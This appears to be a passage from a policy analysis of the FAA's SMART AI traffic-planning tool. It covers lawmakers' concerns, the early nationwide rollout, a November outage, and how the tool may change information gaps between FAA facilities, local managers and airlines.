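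The FAA and the Department of Transportation have mostly replied that people remain in charge. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and said controllers would always control the airspace. The department said SMART produces recommendations for experts to consider and does not manage aircraft in flight. Representative Don Beyer, who had demanded an immediate suspension, said a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). He still co-led the October letter and asked for independently verified tests and feedback from controllers.

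Human review makes it much less likely that a bad recommendation would directly put two aircraft on a collision course, but it is not evidence that the recommendations are good or that reviewers will notice what is missing. Pilots in the airport-choice experiment could also reject the advice, but most of those who received only recommendations missed its flaw.

The lawmakers understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before using it nationwide. The FAA announced the expansion 50 days after the launch, although a 90-day evaluation would have run until 20 December. The FAA did not address the questions about testing and training in its announcement. It may have had good internal evidence for moving early, but it had not published the standard that SMART had to meet.

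On 13 November, three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop departures nationwide for nearly five hours. The Associated Press article *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) reported that officials said SMART was not involved. The FAA explained that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This is reasonable, and the timing alone is weak evidence against it.

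The shutdown nevertheless drew attention to what would happen if SMART itself failed. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats asked about backup arrangements and the data the FAA had used to validate the tool. They also cited reports that the FAA might have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). They wanted answers by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.

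### Which information gaps SMART may narrow or widen

The evidence so far consists of the FAA's description of the tool and its averages for 180 flights. Nobody has published a measurement of how SMART changes what airlines, managers or controllers know, so its effects on information inequality have to be inferred from its design and from experience with earlier systems.

The information gap between FAA facilities seems the most likely to narrow. A manager in one region normally has little reason to study the weather or staffing in another, even when a problem there will affect local traffic a few hours later. A national forecast could show managers the connection in time to act. It could also give airlines the information about bottlenecks that their dispatchers lacked after 1995, if they can see the forecast when they choose routes. According to the fact sheet, airlines will have a shared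 view, but Pope describes only steps inside the FAA.

The dispatcher on the Miami flight would have gained less, because the trouble began after departure. Smith and colleagues suggest alerting dispatchers when a flight leaves its planned route. SMART is mainly for planning before departure, although the FAA says the tool updates its forecasts throughout the day.

SMART could also create an information gap between the specialists in Washington, who see the data behind a recommendation, and the local managers, who must decide whether to use it. A manager told to move six flights to a northern route may not learn that the advice is based on a forecast that a storm will arrive at 15:00. If the storm is late, a manager who doesn't know this can't tell that the advice is out of date. Local managers may also know about things the data do not cover, such as a closed taxiway or an inexperienced controller.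 They can decline the recommendation, but unless they record why, the specialists may repeat the mistake.

Combining 200 data streams in one picture could also hide differences in their age. Controller staffing might change once a shift and aircraft positions every few seconds. As with the weather radar mosaics, the picture could contain old data despite a recent timestamp. The FAA could reduce this risk by showing the age of the data that matter most to each recommendation.

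Airlines may face a new version of the problem that led to CDM. Suppose two airlines each have a flight due in the same crowded 15-minute period. One reports that its flight could easily leave 20 minutes later, while the other reports nothing. A planner minimising total disruption would move the first flight, and might do so every day. That airline would soon have a reason to report less flexibility. The FAA could prevent this by rotating the delays or by giving airlines credit for accepting them, much as the slot rules compensate an airline that gives up a slot it cannot use.

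Airlines for America, the airlines' trade association, welcomed SMART in June and said its members were working closely with the FAA. There is no evidence that airlines are withholding data from the tool. But days before the September launch, airlines still could not find out whether they were allowed to opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), which summarised a Politico report. An airline cannot judge the disadvantages of sharing data if it does not know whether it can refuse a recommendation or how its data will affect the next one.
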